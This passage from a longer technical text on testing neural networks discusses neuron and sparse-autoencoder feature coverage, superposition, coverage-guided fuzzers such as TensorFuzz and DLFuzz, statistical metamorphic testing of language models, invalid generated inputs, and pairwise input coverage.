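### The same dispute about ordinary code

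It would be unfair to hold neuron coverage to a higher standard than code coverage. Yang and colleagues point out that some studies of ordinary software have also found code coverage to be a poor indicator of how well a test suite finds faults. One reason is that a missing rule, such as the forgotten higher tax rate, has no line of code to cover.

Low code coverage is still informative, because tests can't find a mistake in a line they never run. A programmer can usually read the condition above that line and write a test that reaches it. A neuron that no test activates is much harder to act on, because nobody wrote a condition that shows which inputs would activate it. Usman and colleagues found a neuron in one network that no test had covered, and they note that the tests may have missed something or the network may not need that neuron.

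## Sparse features as the thing to cover

Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties of the input, which makes neuron coverage harder to act on. Researchers have therefore looked for features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one recognisable property, such as the input being written in French. A direction can combine many neurons, so there can be far more features than neurons. If researchers could list a model's features, they might use the list as a checklist for testing.

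### Three kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" means mostly zero or mostly unused, and people apply the word to neural networks in three ways.

Neuron activations can be sparse because ReLU sets many of them to zero, but we can learn little from this sparsity about which input properties the tests have covered.

Mixture-of-experts models are also sparse, since they run only a few expert sub-networks for each token. This can make a model's answers depend on the batch, but it doesn't make the experts hard to cover. If a layer has 128 experts and sends each token to eight, a 1,000-token prompt will reach nearly all of them unless the routing is very uneven. Each expert handles many kinds of text, though, so running it once shows very little about how it handles the rest.

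Feature sparsity matters most for testing. A model may represent millions of properties, but only a few apply to any one piece of text, so most tests will miss a fault that appears only when a rare property is present. Sparsity also lets a network pack many features into few neurons, so neuron coverage doesn't show which features the tests activated.

### How one neuron serves several features

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, use "superposition" for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions. In a single layer, the number of dimensions is the number of neurons. The usual model treats the layer's activations $h$ as a sum of feature directions $w_i$, each multiplied by the strength $f_i$ of its feature:

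$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third has to overlap with the others. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with red, green and blue as three arrows 120 degrees apart. The same triangle, turned by 30 degrees, can represent three properties of a text:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
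|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Tax | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Poetry | 0 | −1 |

These neurons have no ReLU, so their values can be negative. To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction. A French news story gives activations of 0.87 and 0.5, which read back as 1 for French and −0.5 each for tax and poetry. If the later layer applies a ReLU, the negative values become 0 and French stays at 1, its correct strength.

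A French text about tax gives activations of 0 and 1. Reading the features back from these gives 0.5 for French, 0.5 for tax and −1 for poetry, so the two correct features come back at half strength. But in a French poem about tax, the three directions cancel out, and the activations are the same as for a text with none of these features. The arrangement works only if all three features rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks use this arrangement more as features become sparser.

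Suppose a tester measures neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.4. The French news story activates both neurons, so coverage is 100% after one test, although no test has involved tax or poetry. Adding a tax question doesn't change coverage, because neuron 2 already counts as covered. A poem on its own drives neither neuron above the threshold, so it can never add to coverage.

Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. Two neurons can represent two features whose directions are at right angles, but if those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features. A neuron that responds to several features therefore doesn't prove superposition, though it causes the same problem for a tester.

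In larger layers, overlap between features can leave faults that random tests are very unlikely to find. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a simplified layer of $d$ neurons in which each of $n$ features is either on or off. They prove that, when the feature directions are well spread, a ReLU can pick out the active features in nearly every combination of up to roughly $d/\log n$ features. They guarantee this for every combination only up to around $\sqrt{d}$ features. With 10,000 neurons and a million features, these limits are about 700 and 100, ignoring constant factors. Between these limits, a random test would almost always pass even if some combinations fail.

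### What rarity costs

Suppose a feature is active on one input in 100,000. By the rule of three, a team needs about 300,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Features this rare are realistic. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. If 160 of those were active on each token, the average feature would be active on one token in 100,000. A long input has more chances to contain a given feature, but rare topics tend to be concentrated in a few documents.

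Finding all the features of this rarity takes surprisingly few extra inputs. With $N$ features that are each active with probability $p$, random testing leaves an average of $N e^{-np}$ of them unseen. To reduce this to 0.05, and so have at least a 95% chance of seeing every feature, a team needs

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(N/0.05)}{p}$$

Covering 10,000 features takes about 1.2 million inputs, four times as many as covering one. This holds even if the features are correlated, as long as the inputs are drawn independently.

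But a single appearance is weak evidence. To show that the model fails on less than 1% of inputs with the feature, the team needs about 300 such inputs without a failure. Finding that many by random sampling takes around 30 million inputs.

Pairs are much worse. If two features of this rarity are independent, they occur together on one input in $10^{10}$, and seeing them once with 95% probability takes about $3 \times 10^{10}$ inputs. At 1,000 inputs per second, that is almost a year. The calculation depends heavily on independence, because in general

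$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Here $P(B \mid A)$ is the share of inputs with $A$ that also have $B$. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

| How the two features are related | Inputs with both | Random inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| A tenth of the inputs with one also have the other | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| They are independent | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |
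| They never occur together | none | no number is enough |

Real features are rarely independent. French text mentions Paris more often than other text does, so that pair takes few test inputs to cover. A legal citation inside a nursery rhyme is probably much rarer than it would be if the two features were independent. If a pair never turns up, the tester can't tell from its absence whether it is impossible or whether some user will eventually send it.

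These difficulties apply only to random inputs. A tester who knows what a feature stands for can write a prompt that contains it, and one prompt can cover many pairs. An input with 64 active features covers 2,016 pairs. Since 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, covering them all would take at least about 25,000 inputs, even if every pair could occur and no two inputs covered the same pair. The tester first needs a list of features, though, to write such prompts.

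### From a sparse autoencoder to a coverage score

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. It first computes a strength $z_i$ for every feature and then tries to rebuild the original activations:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

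$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features. After training, each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. The features have no names at first, so researchers usually show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and ask it for a description.

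Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, define a coverage score over such a dictionary. Let $g_i(x)$ be the highest strength that feature $i$ reaches on any token of input $x$. Adapted to a test set $T$, their score is

$$\text{FC}(T) = \frac{|\{i \in R : g_i(x) > \delta \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|R|}$$

The set $R$ contains the features that matter for the task and are active somewhere in a large reference collection. A tester could use logged user prompts as the collection. This measure is neuron coverage with features in place of neurons, and it still needs a threshold, $\delta$. In the two-neuron example, the French news story would score one third instead of 100%. The measure also meets the formal requirements that Kim and colleagues set for neuron criteria.

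### Few direct uses in testing

Li and colleagues use the score to improve training data. They ask a language model which features matter for a task, then find which of these the existing data lacks. A language model writes candidate examples from each missing feature's description, and they keep the examples that activate the feature strongly enough. Coverage correlated with performance after training ($r = 0.95$). On an instruction-following test, training on 2,000 examples made this way gave results comparable to training on an earlier dataset of 300,000.

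This is a better result than Yang and colleagues got when they retrained image classifiers on failures that raised neuron coverage. But Li and colleagues didn't study tests that expose faults, which are different from examples that teach a model something new.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, by Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), comes closest to what a tester wants. It measures how well existing benchmarks cover the features in a dictionary. Each feature's score is its average strength in a benchmark divided by the average over all features, so no threshold is needed. In a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, 314 features, about 1% of the total, were essentially missing from ten common benchmarks. One was described as "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", and another concerned regulatory compliance. A company that sells a legal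 assistant would want to know about both gaps.

Individual benchmarks had much larger gaps, and nine of the ten missed at least 30% of the features. Most of those gaps may be harmless, since a set of arithmetic problems needn't cover football. A language model classified only 5% to 35% of the Llama features as relevant to any given benchmark. In another analysis, computer security and compilers were among the least covered topics in SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks. This fits its sources, since none of the 12 projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool.

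Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a concept that the model doesn't represent. Code coverage similarly can't detect a rule that is missing from the code. They also stress that an active feature doesn't mean the model is competent, so they measure performance separately. A low score on a feature may only mean that the feature tends to appear in hard questions.

There is little other work on feature coverage as a measure of test quality. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a set of safety tests covers directions learned from a small sample of harmful prompts, and doesn't use a sparse autoencoder. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses an autoencoder, but to find slices rather than measure coverage. It trains a dictionary of 3,000 features on descriptions of words in context, combined with the probabilities that two language models gave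 those words. Each feature groups words in similar contexts, and *BEHAVIORBOX* keeps the groups on which one model clearly predicts better. This found differences between models whose average scores were nearly equal, which could help with regression testing, but it doesn't measure what a test set has missed.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

A coverage score depends on the list of features being covered, and that list can change with the autoencoder's random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired up the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles).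 Only 30% of features were shared for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for a smaller model and dictionary.

Even with nine dictionaries trained from different seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other. The rarest features were the least likely to recur, and those are the ones a tester is most likely to have missed. Many of the unshared features also had good descriptions, so a tester can't filter them out by reading the descriptions.

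The amount of training data matters as well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on less data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. By the same strict definition, one type of autoencoder shared 2% of its features with the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Its reconstructions were already close to the reference's, so low reconstruction error does not guarantee a stable list of features. For another type of autoencoder, one matched pair with only moderately similar directions consisted of a feature for medical words and a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

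Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, though most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The difference from Paulo and Belrose's figures probably comes partly from a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule, which compared only the decoder directions.

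Removing the unstable features hurt the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their rarity. As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in each run. Different seeds seem to divide that region into different features.

A team could train several dictionaries and count only the features that recur. This would make the score more stable, but it could remove some of the rare cases the team wants to find. The evidence that unstable features matter little comes from average prediction error, and a fault that affects one input in 100,000 hardly changes that average.

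### When an active feature is the wrong sign

Even with one fixed dictionary, a feature can be active when the property it represents is absent, or inactive when that property is present. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with too few features merges correlated ones. In their simplest case, there are two true features, the second occurs only with the first, and the autoencoder has room for only one. It learns the first plus about a quarter as much of the second, because this lowers the reconstruction error. In dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features on real language models, the effect became much weaker as the dictionaries grew, but it appeared in all of them.

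Widening the dictionary causes another problem, called absorption. A feature for American cities may not activate on New York and Detroit because those cities have features of their own. The coverage report could then list American cities as untested even after a hundred prompts about New York.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured how often features miss texts they should respond to. A language model was given examples that activate a feature and wrote ten similar texts, and the paper counted how many activated it. Of 1,347 features with clear descriptions, 82 responded to at most half of the generated texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of real examples, so the failures were rarely due to poorly generated texts.

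If a feature responds to one suitable text in five, a tester needs 14 such texts for a 95% chance of covering it. Most of the features Tian and colleagues tested scored well on sensitivity, the share of suitable texts a feature responds to, but they had to exclude about 80% of their sample beforehand, including features too rare to supply 15 examples. Sensitivity was also lower on average in wider dictionaries, which include more of the rare features.

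Some features are hard to write tests for. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, checked whether the output tokens that a feature most promotes form a coherent group, such as different forms of "trust". Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models passed, though the cut-offs were a matter of judgement. A feature that fails may still be useful, for example by steering the next layer's attention, but a tester can't easily write a prompt for it.

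A team may not need a dictionary for properties it can name. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect 113 properties from a model's activations, such as whether a headline had been on the front page. A selection procedure that could choose between standard methods and classifiers built on sparse features chose the sparse features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and accuracy on new examples fell slightly on average. Sparse features didn't consistently help with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data either. A team that wants to know whether its tests include requests for legal advice can train a simple classifier or read the prompts.

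*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and finds that a feature's success by one measure is often weak evidence of its success by another. A feature can have a convincing description even if the model doesn't use it, and it can be useful for a task without having a convincing description or being used by the model. The review also warns against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent. Even in artificial data with 128 known features, one experiment it cites recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active features per input but only 23.4% with 50. Recovery can't be measured this way in a real language model because its true features aren't known.

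### Expensive, and relative to a dictionary

Sparse features can be covered in principle, because a fixed dictionary has a finite number of them and random testing will eventually reach every one that users' inputs activate. Covering every combination of features is infeasible, but so is covering every path through ordinary software, where programmers settle for covering each branch.

The more serious difference is that the list of features depends on the autoencoder used to find them. Two tools that measure branch coverage find the same branches, because a programmer wrote them into the code. Two autoencoders can produce mostly different features, and there is no source code to check them against. "Our tests cover 90% of the model's features" therefore has no clear meaning unless the dictionary and the threshold are specified. Requiring 80% coverage would be as arbitrary for features as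 it was for neurons.

It makes more sense to compare sets of prompts using the same dictionary. If a new batch of prompts activates 400 features that the old tests never reached, someone can read those prompts and judge whether they are new. If logged user prompts often activate a feature that no test does, that is a good reason to write tests for it. Repeating both comparisons with a second dictionary trained from another seed is a useful check. Bohacek and colleagues compared dictionaries from two models and found the same broad themes but not the same features, so a gap that covers a whole theme is more trustworthy than a gap in a single feature.

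Retraining the model raises the problem again, since a dictionary describes the activations of one checkpoint. The team can train a new dictionary, but then the old and new scores aren't comparable. It can also keep the old checkpoint and its dictionary and run every future test set through them, which keeps the scores comparable. But those scores describe only the prompts and can't reveal a feature that the new model has learned.

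## Fuzzing a neural network

A fuzzer doesn't need a coverage percentage, only a sign that an input has reached something new.

The random fuzzer that Miller and colleagues ran in 1989 lacked even that. Popular modern fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer are coverage-guided. They keep a pool of inputs, starting with a few ordinary examples called seeds, and repeat four steps, which Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, summarise roughly as follows:

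1. Pick an input from the pool.
2. Change it at random, for example by flipping some bits or splicing in part of another input.
3. Run the program on the result and record which branches it takes.
4. Report the input if the program crashes, and add it to the pool if it reached a new branch.

Adding inputs to the pool can greatly reduce the number of tries needed to find a crash. Suppose a program crashes on any file that starts with `TAXR` and checks the four letters one at a time. Each letter is one byte with 256 possible values, so guessing all four at random takes about 4.3 billion tries on average ($256^4$). A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first file that starts with `T`, because that file gets past the first check, and then only has to find the next letter. If each mutation replaces one of the four bytes and the fuzzer always continues from its best file, it needs about 1,000 tries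 per letter, or 4,000 in all.

A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the $256^{100}$ possible files of 100 bytes, so fuzzing doesn't depend on full coverage of the inputs. It relies on the assumptions that new branches are a sign of progress and that failures are easy to recognise, usually because the program crashes. Programmers can make more failures recognisable, usually by compiling the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that turns memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array, into crashes. *Finding Bugs in TensorFlow with LibFuzzer*, a 2017 blog post, describes this practice.

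Neither assumption holds for a trained network. It takes nearly the same branches for every input, and its wrong answers look just like its right ones.

### How TensorFuzz works

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, kept the fuzzing loop and replaced both signals. Their program starts with at least one valid input, such as an image of the right size or a text made of characters the network knows. It picks inputs from the pool at random but prefers recent ones. At time $t$, it picks an input that joined the pool at time $t_k$ with probability

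$$p_k = \frac{e^{t_k - t}}{\sum_j e^{t_j - t}}$$

TensorFuzz mutates an image by adding random noise, and the user can limit how far any pixel moves from its value in the original seed. It mutates text by deleting, adding or replacing one character.

It then runs the network and reads out a list of activations $a(x)$, often only the final scores or the layer before them. The new input joins the pool if its activations are further than a distance $L$ from those of every input already there:

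$$\min_{x' \in \text{pool}} \lVert a(x) - a(x') \rVert > L$$

An approximate nearest-neighbour search keeps this check fast. Finally, a test that the user supplies decides whether the output counts as a failure.

The first experiment looked for NaN ("not a number"), the value that floating-point arithmetic gives for operations such as 0 divided by 0. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe loss calculation. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the dataset produced a NaN. The fuzzer found a NaN in each of ten runs, while ten random searches of 100,000 samples found none. A NaN is as easy to recognise as a crash, so this was mainly a test of the new coverage signal. However, part of the fuzzer's advantage may come from accumulating mutations. A control that kept some mutated images at random would show how much the coverage signal adds.

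The second experiment used a digit classifier trained without the unsafe calculation and a copy of it that used 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. When the fuzzer could change each pixel by up to 0.4, it found altered images on which the versions disagreed for 70% of the seed images it tried. Random search found no disagreements with the same number of mutations.

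Odena and Goodfellow call these disagreements real errors. If the image shows a clear digit, at least one version must be wrong. But shortening the numbers changes the scores only slightly, so the fuzzer most likely found images on which the original network's top two scores were nearly tied. We can't tell from the experiment how often users would send such an image.

TensorFuzz also searched for starting texts that would make a small language model trained on Shakespeare produce any of ten banned words. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of the words, and random search got it to produce one.

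### Choosing the distance

The pool depends heavily on $L$. In the earlier example with four neurons, the activations were (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.3) for input A, (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) for B and (0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.6) for C. The distance is 0.59 from A to B, 0.60 from B to C and 0.82 from A to C. If the pool starts with A and the fuzzer tries B and then C, the result is:

| $L$ | Inputs in the pool |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | A, B and C |
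| 0.7 | A and C |
| 0.9 | A |

The order matters too. With $L = 0.7$ and a pool that starts with B, the fuzzer rejects both A and C.

If $L$ is close to zero, nearly every mutation joins the pool. The fuzzer then searches at random, and the nearest-neighbour search slows as the pool grows. DeepHunter, a fuzzer for image classifiers by Xie and colleagues, uses neuron-based criteria and can have the same problem. It therefore divides each neuron's range into buckets and discards inputs that reach only buckets it has already filled.

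If $L$ is too high, the fuzzer adds almost nothing to the pool. Suppose one mutation moves the activations by at most 0.1 and $L$ is 0.5. Six mutations in the same direction could reach a new region, but the fuzzer discards the result of the first, so it only searches randomly around the seeds.

Xie and colleagues had a similar problem with a signal that was too coarse. On one network, plain neuron coverage stopped rising after 24 batches of images, so DeepHunter could add nothing more to its pool. It found no errors on that network using neuron coverage, but found between 6,100 and 7,900 with each of the five other criteria.

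Random variation in the network sets a lower limit on $L$. If two runs on the same input give activations further apart than $L$, the fuzzer treats the second run as new coverage. TensorFuzz then stores the input twice, which Odena and Goodfellow admit is naive. This does little harm if it is rare, but a very random network could fill the pool with copies. A tester can run each seed several times to see how far its activations move, then set $L$ above that distance but below the distance one mutation can move them. If no such value exists, averaging the activations over several runs will reduce the noise.

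### What can replace the crash

DeepXplore, the program by Pei and colleagues, looks for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. If an input has only one right answer, at least one of the networks must be wrong, so nobody has to label the input. But the method misses any mistake that all the networks share. Disagreements are also common between networks that work as well as can be expected. Zhuang and colleagues found that two such networks, from separate training runs, disagreed on about 15% of photos.

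A tester may not have several similar networks, as Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018) point out in *DLFuzz*. Their program needs only one, because it compares the network's answers before and after a change too small for people to notice. It finds such changes by moving the pixels in the direction that increases

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j$$

where $c$ is the score of the original answer, the $c_i$ are the scores of the $k$ runners-up, and the $n_j$ are the activations of $m$ neurons that it wants to cover. The first two terms push the image towards another answer, and the last one rewards coverage. This makes DLFuzz closer to an adversarial attack than to a fuzzer that mutates inputs at random.

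Starting from 20 digit images, DLFuzz produced 47 failing images for the smallest network and DeepXplore produced 20. Some of the 47 must be variants of the same starting image, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean more separate faults.

A tester can also state a property that every output must have, such as probabilities that add up to 1 or a tool call in the correct format. A later version of *TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019) combined fuzzing with such properties and found broken loss functions in popular code on GitHub. It is clear whether an output has these properties, but a wrong answer can have all of them.

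### Metamorphic relations when answers vary

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how outputs should relate when an input changes in a known way. For the tax function, raising an income that is already above 10,000 by 500 should raise the tax by 100. A tester can check this without knowing the right tax for either income. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as

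$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

If two inputs have the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$, such as one being a paraphrase of the other, their outputs must have the relation $\mathcal{R}_o$, such as being equal.

One study collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers and tested 36 of them on three language models, running about 560,000 tests. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, with rates from 0% to 80% for individual relations. Checking answers against labels found more faults, as expected, because a model that makes the same mistake twice can satisfy a relation. But the relations also exposed failures that the labels missed.

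This definition treats $f(x)$ as a single output. When a model samples its answers, a violation may be ordinary random variation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* and call for repeated runs and significance tests.

Suppose a shop uses a language model to decide on refunds, and the relation says that changing the customer's name must not change the decision. The model approves a particular request in 80% of runs. Two runs with the same name then disagree with probability

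$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$$

Now suppose the model approves only 60% of the time with a different name. That is a serious fault, but two runs with different names disagree only somewhat more often:

$$0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 44\%$$

If the model approved the original request half the time, a run with the original name and a run with the other name would disagree half the time, whatever the approval rate for the other name. Counting disagreements would then not show whether changing the name affected approval.

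The tester should instead compare the two approval rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and require that $|p_1 - p_2| \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest difference the shop will accept. If 100 runs with each name give 80 and 60 approvals, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.12$$

The true difference is therefore probably between 8 and 32 points, which violates the relation if $\delta$ is 5 points. With eight and six approvals out of ten, the difference could easily be due to chance.

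*Testing Scientific Software*, a 2018 literature review, describes statistical metamorphic testing of programs with random outputs, including a health care simulation. It also notes that a statistical oracle can't determine whether a single test case has passed.

Over many requests, the effects of a name can cancel out, because it may help with some requests and hurt with others. To avoid this, the shop can run every request twice with each name. Let $D_{\text{between}}$ be the probability that two runs with different names disagree, and $D_{\text{within}}$ the probability that two runs with the same name disagree, averaged over both names. For each request,

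$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

In the example, this is $0.44 - 0.40 = 0.04$, the square of 0.2. The squares can't cancel, so their average over all requests is zero only if the name never matters. But small effects become hard to see, since a difference of 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025.

Fixing the seed makes a violation repeatable, but the violation may still be due to chance. Changing the name also changes the token scores slightly, so the same random draw may pick a different token. A fuzzer that tries a million mutations will find many violations of this kind, so a tester should rerun each violation with new seeds before reporting it.

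### Failures that are not faults

Ordinary programs often reject bad input, but a network that classifies animals will name an animal even when given a picture of a car. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if people who know the field can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Even a valid input can give a misleading test result if the mutation has changed its correct label.

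They had 220 people judge images from five test generators, including DeepXplore and DLFuzz, with two people judging each image. A classifier had given every image a different label from its seed's, so a tester would normally have counted all of them as faults. The generators did worst on photos of house numbers:

| Generator | Valid images | Valid images that still showed the original digit | Real failures, roughly |
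|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| SINVAD | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The figures exclude images on which the two people disagreed about validity, about a quarter to a third of the total. SINVAD's images come from a generative network, and most looked like real house numbers. But the seeds all showed a 5, and SINVAD had usually changed the 5 into another digit, so the classifier was correct not to label the image 5.

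These results come from only 100 images per generator. Results were better on other data. For example, DLFuzz kept the original digit in 99% of its valid handwritten images. Guo and colleagues had also checked all 366 failing images from their own DLFuzz experiments on handwritten digits and ImageNet photos, and found none whose content had changed. The house numbers are small and blurry, so people may have misread some for reasons unrelated to the mutation.

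Automatic filters can remove some invalid images. Riccio and Tonella tried two, both of which use a network trained on the classifier's own training data to reject images unlike that data. The filters matched human judgments of validity 78% of the time overall. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, one filter matched them only 11% of the time, mostly because it rejected readable digits whose background wasn't fully black. Such a filter may therefore remove the unusual but valid inputs that a tester most wants.

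DeepHunter limits the mutations instead. It may shift, scale, shear or rotate an image only once. It can change the brightness, contrast, blur or noise repeatedly, but it must either change few pixels or keep every change small. The published version of *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that 98% of the resulting images were valid.

A mutation can also preserve the meaning of an input and still produce something no user would send. In *CoCoFuzzing*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested models that describe or name pieces of code. They inserted unused variables and branches that never run, which don't change what the code does. Inserted code made up about 9% of a program on average after one mutation and 60% after ten, so they stopped at three mutations.

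Metamorphic relations cause false alarms too. Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. If those violations were typical, the 18% violation rate corresponds to a real failure rate of about 11%. *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing logical reasoning, distinguishes two causes of false alarms. The rewritten question may no longer mean what it should, or the testing program may misread the model's answer.

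Sometimes the relation is wrong, even for ordinary software. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for a program that reads YAML, a text format common in configuration files. The test assumed that adding spaces at the end of a file never changes its content, but in some valid YAML files it does. The test triggered 141 crashes, all from failed assertions. ChatGPT's fix handled cases like the examples it had seen, but other false alarms remained.

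A raw count of failing inputs is therefore a poor measure of a fuzzer. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) uses a better procedure. It first counts the inputs that cause a misclassification, then the valid ones among them, and then the valid ones whose correct label hasn't changed. I would also group the remaining failures by seed, so that 50 variants of one image don't count as 50 faults.

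### What researchers fuzz now

Researchers published at least 125 studies on fuzzing AI systems between 2018 and February 2026. The studies tested:

| Target | Studies |
|---|---|
| Trained models | 59 |
| Machine learning libraries and frameworks | 38 |
| Compilers and other software that turns models into fast code | 14 |
| Whole systems, such as self-driving software | 13 |
| Both a model and a whole system | 1 |

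To recognise failures, 44 studies checked outputs against rules, including metamorphic relations, 35 compared different models or implementations, 26 looked for crashes or similar errors, and 25 looked for unexpected changes in behaviour. Some studies used several of these methods. Wrong classifications were the most common kind of failure, in 49 studies, followed by crashes in 33 and numerical discrepancies in 29.

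Choosing an oracle and keeping inputs valid remain difficult. Strict limits on mutations can exclude the unusual inputs that reveal faults, while loose limits allow meaningless ones. Most methods also work for only one kind of target, because a rule for rotating images does not apply to programs or driving scenarios. Fuzzers are hard to compare because studies use different models, time limits and definitions of failure.

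### Where ordinary fuzzing still works

Ordinary fuzzing works well on the code around a model. When a model calls a tool, for example, a parser reads the call from the model's text. The parser has real branches, and a crash is a bug whatever the input. A fuzzer can test the parser without running the model, so each try takes very little compute. The same applies to code that decodes images, loads files or passes requests to tools.

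Libraries and compilers take a little more work to fuzz. A function that multiplies two arrays rejects them if their sizes don't match, so random arrays rarely get past the first check. Some fuzzers therefore take the allowed sizes and types from the library's documentation. To test a compiler, a fuzzer can generate small networks and compare the compiled version's results with those of a slower reference version. The compiler may change the order of addition, which can change the results slightly, so the tester has to allow enough difference to avoid false alarms but not so much that it hides real bugs.

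## Covering the inputs and estimating what remains untested

Most tests of a model use inputs that somebody wrote or collected, so a team needs to know which inputs it has left out. Neuron and feature coverage can reveal gaps inside the network, but retraining makes their scores hard to compare. A team can also look for gaps in the inputs themselves, which stay the same when the weights change.

### Conditions and their combinations

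The simplest method is to list what can vary. For the shop's refund assistant, the list might include the customer's language, the type of product, the age of the order and the tone of the message. With ten such conditions of four values each, testing every combination takes

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

tests. Covering every pair of values is much cheaper. There are 45 ways to choose two conditions and 16 ways to combine their values, which makes 720 pairs, and each test covers 45 of them at once. A team therefore needs at least 16 tests. A program that always picks the test with the most new pairs usually needs about 30, and even 100 random tests miss only about one pair on average.

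Pairwise testing works well if most faults depend on one or two conditions. Suppose the assistant fails only on Greek messages about gifts ordered over a year ago. One in 64 combinations of those three conditions triggers the fault, so 30 tests have roughly a 38% chance of triggering it. Covering all 7,680 triples takes at least 64 tests.

Testing each combination of input conditions is harder with a language model because thousands of different messages fit one combination, and the model may answer only some of them correctly. One passing test shows only that the team has tried the combination, and estimating a pass rate takes many more messages. The list of combinations also leaves out any condition that nobody thought of, such as customers pasting in a whole email thread.

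### A learned map of the inputs

Conditions for photos are hard to list, so *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* (Byun, 2022) trains a separate network to find them. This network, a variational autoencoder, compresses each image into $d$ numbers, with similar images getting similar numbers. The tester divides each number's range into $k$ sections that hold equal shares of the training images, which gives $k^d$ cells. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test.

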